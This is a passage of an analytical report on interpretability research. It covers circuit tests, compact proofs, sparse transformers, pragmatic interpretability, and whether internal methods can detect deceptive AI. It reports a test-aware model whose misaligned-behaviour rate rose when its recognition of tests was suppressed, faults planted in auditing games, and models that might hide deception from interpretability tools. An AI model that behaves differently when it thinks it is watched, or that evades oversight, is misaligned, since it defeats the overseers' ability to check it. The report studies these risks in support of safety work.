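Predictions on new inputs can separate a true explanation from a convincing false one. Networks A and B give the same output for every pair of zeros and ones, but for x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Some new inputs may not expose a false explanation, however. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained worked on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new. Investigators should therefore ask what shortcut could have produced the earlier success and choose inputs on which it would fail.

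A simple baseline shows whether an explanation needs the network's internals. For film reviews, the baseline could be a program that counts positive and negative words. If it were right 80% of the time and a probe 82% of the time, the activations would add only two percentage points. A similar comparison showed that activation oracles could often answer questions without receiving any activations. But a strong baseline doesn't prove an internal explanation false, because the network may also be counting words.

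The most direct check is to try a method on a network whose mechanism is already known, which is also why Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The true explanation includes both paths. A common test for circuits switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuit with both neurons passes, but so do A alone and B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the true explanation and leaves a tie between the two incomplete ones.

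Further interventions resolve this. If an investigator sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. It would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons. With an ordinary network, an investigator who stopped after the first test could not have known that the test was too weak.

The planted faults in auditing games provide only part of this check, because the researchers know what behaviour they trained into the model but usually not which mechanism the training produced. A network with weights set by hand has a known mechanism, but it is small and tidy, so success on it may not carry over to a language model. Failure is more informative, because if a method can't find the mechanism in a network of three neurons, we need a good reason to expect it to work on a model with billions of parameters.

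## Does reliable diagnosis need a complete account of the network?

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section and still leave out most of the network. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think nobody can vouch for a model while part of it is unexplained. Cammarata thinks a complete account may be achievable. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind aims for useful partial explanations. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think neurons and circuits are the wrong things to study.

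### What a partial account can miss

To explain a known error, an investigator has to find its cause. Ruling out serious faults is harder, because a fault may be in a part of the model nobody examined, or in a combination of parts that look harmless separately, like the neurons for pointed objects and socks in Nanda's example.

Suppose those two neurons have values a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a later neuron computes h = ReLU(a + b − 1), so it is active only when both of them are. An investigator who also examined h would discover this, so the example shows that a list of labels is incomplete without the connections. But some combinations have their effect outside the network. For example, an agent might read a password in one step and send an email in the next, and each step might look normal on its own. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue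 that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole.

A description of a neuron may also fail on inputs that nobody has examined. If it holds for all 10,000 passages tested, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 3 in 10,000 (at that rate, a sample this large would contain none about 5% of the time). Even this limit applies only to similar passages. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore wants Goodfire's descriptions of neurons tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

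Some guarantees need only a partial account of the network. In the network for |x − y|, both neurons use ReLU and both outgoing weights are positive. This proves that the output is never negative, even if nobody knows the incoming weights and one outgoing weight has the wrong positive value. A program that blocks every action not on an allowed list can guarantee that a web agent takes only allowed actions, without any knowledge of the network. But nobody knows how to state "this model will not deceive anyone" as a property that could be proved from a few weights or enforced by a simple filter.

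### Trading understanding for a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how well one must understand a model to guarantee its performance. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works. But this is the longest proof, and it becomes impossible for longer inputs or larger vocabularies.

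Knowing the mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. These models have one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Because the head computes a weighted average, the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds a particular wrong answer's is a sum of terms, one for each number in the input (ignoring a common positive factor and small effects of position).

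Suppose the largest number and the last number, which supplies the query, together add 3 to this margin. In either of the two remaining places, a 20 subtracts 1 and a 35 subtracts 0.5. Two 20s leave a margin of 1, two 35s leave 2, and one of each leaves 1.5. Because the mixture's margin lies between the other two, an investigator who has checked both repeated cases doesn't need to check it. That leaves roughly 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and repeated number, 64 times fewer than before. The guarantee is slightly weaker, because if the model fails on two 20s, this proof doesn't cover the mixtures that contain a 20, although the model may get many of them right.

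Even shorter proofs replace the model's exact weights with a simple pattern, such as "larger numbers get more attention", and assume that deviations from the pattern do as much harm as they could. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave bounds closer to the true accuracy. An investigator who understands less has to accept a longer proof or a weaker bound.

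The main obstacle was the irregularities, because a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the harmful direction. If 100 of them can each shift a score by up to 0.1, the proof has to allow for a total shift of 10, although random shifts would typically add up to about 1. A language model has far more irregularities and many layers in which they can build up.

A bound on accuracy also may not be the guarantee a developer wants. A model that is right on 99.9% of the 16.8 million inputs still gets almost 16,800 wrong, and the developer can't tell from the bound which ones. For a language model, the developer would first have to define a right answer and decide which texts to measure accuracy on. Still, the study makes the disagreement about completeness more precise. A proof can leave some of the network's structure unexplained, but it then takes more computation or gives a weaker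 bound.

### Searching for circuits in the worst case

A complete account would also require finding the circuits, and no investigator can try every set of components. Forty components have more than a trillion possible subsets. The language model sketched at the start of this report has 800,000 neurons, and the number of possible subsets of them is about 241,000 digits long.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many natural searches for circuits in networks made only of MLP layers are intractable in the worst case. These include the search for the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, any method that always succeeds will sometimes need time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Many of these searches stay hard even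 if an approximate answer is enough.

More modest searches can be quick. Suppose an investigator wants a working circuit with at least one essential component. They put the neurons in any order and keep only the first half. If the network still shows the behaviour, they try keeping fewer, and otherwise more, halving the range each time. After about 20 tests on 800,000 neurons, they have a number m such that the first m neurons produce the behaviour and the first m − 1 do not, so neuron m is essential to that circuit. The circuit may contain thousands of useless neurons, and a different order could give a different result, but the investigator has found a component worth examining.

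Worst-case proofs show that the search is hard on some networks, but those can be deliberately awkward constructions, so the search may be easier on an ordinary trained network. Companies routinely solve large scheduling and routing problems that are intractable in the same sense, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Trained networks may have helpful structure too. There is less reason for optimism when someone has deliberately hidden a fault in a network, because that person could look for a structure that defeats the search. Not every diagnosis needs the smallest circuit, either. In the previous section's example with two redundant paths, the smallest circuit was not the true one.

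### Could the whole be easier than a part?

Cammarata expects each explained part of a network to narrow down the explanations for the others. An imaginary example from the newsletter Hyperdimensional helps show why. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces all of them, though that could be a coincidence. Someone who studies only this neuron can test it on more products, but someone who has also explained its neighbours can check whether it takes input from neurons for Italian names and places, and whether the neurons it feeds into have anything to do with Italy.

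The gain could be large. Suppose ten neurons have four plausible descriptions each, which makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If every connection between them rules out half of the remaining combinations, ten connections leave 1,024 and twenty leave one. Real connections would narrow the list more slowly, because several may rule out the same combinations. Wrong descriptions can also be consistent with one another, especially if one AI system wrote all the descriptions from the same texts. The XOR network in the previous section still had thousands of explanations, even though every part of it was visible. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, as one would expect from Cammarata's argument.

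He also thinks the labour is manageable, because AI agents can run the experiments. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, although the evidence on neurons described earlier does not establish how many of them an explanation needs. A full set of descriptions could still be unreliable. If each description has a 99% chance of being right and an explanation depends on 100 of them, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%, assuming independent errors. Hyperdimensional quotes an older, more pessimistic suggestion from Olah that much of the network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

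A complete account of a network might also be too detailed for people to understand. A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, calls full human understanding unattainable because AI systems absorb so much of the world's detail. The reader argues that looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve the problem, since a perfect answer also has to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. This is a good objection to claims of certainty but a weaker one to Cammarata's proposal, because software could store the account and search it for exceptions, as long as people could check the software.

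### Networks with few connections

Gao has also tried to make complete explanations easier by changing the network. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on computer code. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

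One task was to end quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, single or double. In the sparse model, early neurons produce two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the model must close the quotation. The researchers tested whether this circuit was enough for the task by fixing everything outside it at its average value.

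In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for the sentence about Mary and John. The older circuit has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and doesn't explain the MLPs. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the resulting circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team built new models to be easy to explain while Wang and colleagues had to work with the existing GPT-2 Small.

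The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser made it less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Gao adds that a neuron picked at random from one of these models is usually much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits. So nobody has a complete account of even one of these sparse models.

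He hopes to build a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use it to learn how to explain GPT-1's successors. Another idea is to link a sparse model to an existing model and use the sparse one to explain a narrow part of the existing model's behaviour. For diagnosis, the link would need careful testing, because even a perfect explanation of the sparse model would miss any fault in the existing model that the sparse one didn't learn.

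Gao compares partial methods to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a fix worked can't tell when it will stop working, whereas real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models. This is a persuasive reason to want complete explanations, but it doesn't show that researchers will get them. Gao himself says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests his team can devise.

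### Explanations judged by their use

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties. Nanda's team was disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering and stopped pursuing it. They now choose a practical aim, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and start with the simplest methods. They see no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

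The main example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference between them while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't know how the model recognised tests, and more elaborate tools did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said, in stronger language, that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding was useless for this problem.

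The example shows that a partial understanding can be useful. But side effects of such an intervention are hard to rule out, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. A fuller account of the mechanism might make that easier.

Nanda was also willing to accept partial coverage when he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2025. The programme's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, if other safety methods filled the gaps. That would catch about 81% of all uses of concepts. If a harmful plan involved five concepts and the misses were independent, an investigator would have a 99.98% chance of seeing at least one of them, but only a 35% chance of seeing all five. This coverage is enough if any one of the concepts is alarming by itself, but it helps much less if the plan looks harmful only when all five are seen together.

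Some critics think that this approach will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that internal methods involve overhead that behavioural methods don't, but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so the surviving projects are those that score well rather than those that explain the most. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others reply that most progress comes from modest steps. The team does let its members explore freely for a limited time, ideally two weeks, before they look for a task that tests what they think they have found. Such a test is a reasonable way to catch false discoveries, but two weeks is very short for developing a new theory.

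Fazl Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), proposes instead to judge an explanation's usefulness by whether it helps a specialist notice a mistake. Suppose a medical AI system attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common at the patient's age. A doctor who sees that explanation may know that the assumption doesn't hold for this patient. Under Barez's research plan, which is not yet a working system, the doctor would say so in ordinary language, and an AI agent would find the responsible components, choose an edit, predict its side effects and change the model permanently.

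Asking whether specialists catch more errors is a good test because an explanation can't pass it merely by sounding convincing. Permanent correction is riskier, since repeated edits have damaged models before and specialists can be wrong. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The AI system diagnoses a lung infection, and the proposed correction gives more weight to jet lag. But a long flight is a known risk factor for a blood clot in the lung, which can cause both symptoms and be fatal. An edit that made the model favour jet lag in such cases would be dangerous even if it changed the weights precisely.

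### Is the mechanism the wrong level?

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard a large model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

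Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that such a system has a short description. If a paragraph could capture everything that terabytes of weights do, the model would hardly need to be so large. A short summary can describe the main patterns, but it leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's remaining argument is that the returns on years of interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". They describe a DeepMind study that spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found components that worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, disputes this kind of claim with examples of better image classifiers and language-model designs that came out of interpretability work. Those examples are improvements in performance,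 though, and give little evidence about finding faults. Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in May 2025, before most of the investigations of real failures described earlier in this report.

They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons that represent a broad property such as honesty, then strengthening or suppressing those patterns. This is partly because models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests that single components matter less than how they are organised. But broad patterns also leave out unusual cases. As the evidence on steering showed, a direction averaged over many examples can work on most inputs and have the opposite effect on others. The objection about compression therefore applies to these patterns too.

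The objection is also weaker against diagnosing a single error, which doesn't require a summary of the whole model. But if thousands of weak influences combined to produce the error, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right that a list of components explains very little. Their practical advice is close to that of Nanda's team, whose favourite example also uses a single direction. The two groups disagree mainly about whether studying finer detail is likely to be worth the effort.

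### Deception and the 2027 goal

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, set a much higher goal, something like a medical scan for AI that could find a tendency to lie or seek power as well as more ordinary weaknesses. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about a scan reliable even for very advanced AI, but still bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. He worried that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

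Concern about deception was an important reason for this hope. A deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but faking its internal states as well seems harder. Nanda once accepted this argument. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable but argues that internal methods have equally serious problems. These methods miss things, researchers have no right answers to check them against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, but failing to find one shows little, because the investigator may have overlooked it.

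One reader replies that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception hidden there. This would work if "understood" meant that the explanation could replace the original computation without carrying anything else along. Existing explanations fall far short of that standard. Another participant estimates that the best ones explain 20 to 50% of the small parts they cover. A third still worries about what might emerge from many parts that each make sense, as in the earlier example of the pointed objects and the socks.

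Nanda concludes that developers should use several imperfect methods together. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal method misses 60%. If they fail independently, both miss only 12%, so even a poor internal method helps. But to get below 0.1%, a developer would need eleven such internal methods, all independent of one another and of the behavioural tests. If the methods tend to miss the same models, adding more will help much less. Nanda is pessimistic mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, and he expects earlier ones to be easier to check.

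A counterargument in the same discussion is that laboratory comparisons may overstate how well behavioural methods work. Companies train their public models much more heavily than researchers train models with planted faults, and much of this training makes the models sound friendly. This could make a model's writing less revealing than its activations. If so, internal methods would look better on public models than in auditing games, although training can also change the activations.

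Amodei does not appear to have said publicly whether he still expects to meet the 2027 goal. In a progress update dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic writes that interpretability methods have become an important part of how it assesses whether its models are aligned. This is progress in putting the methods to use, but it is a smaller claim than Amodei's, because a method can contribute to every assessment without detecting most problems. To show that its methods detect most problems, Anthropic would have to report how many known faults they miss.
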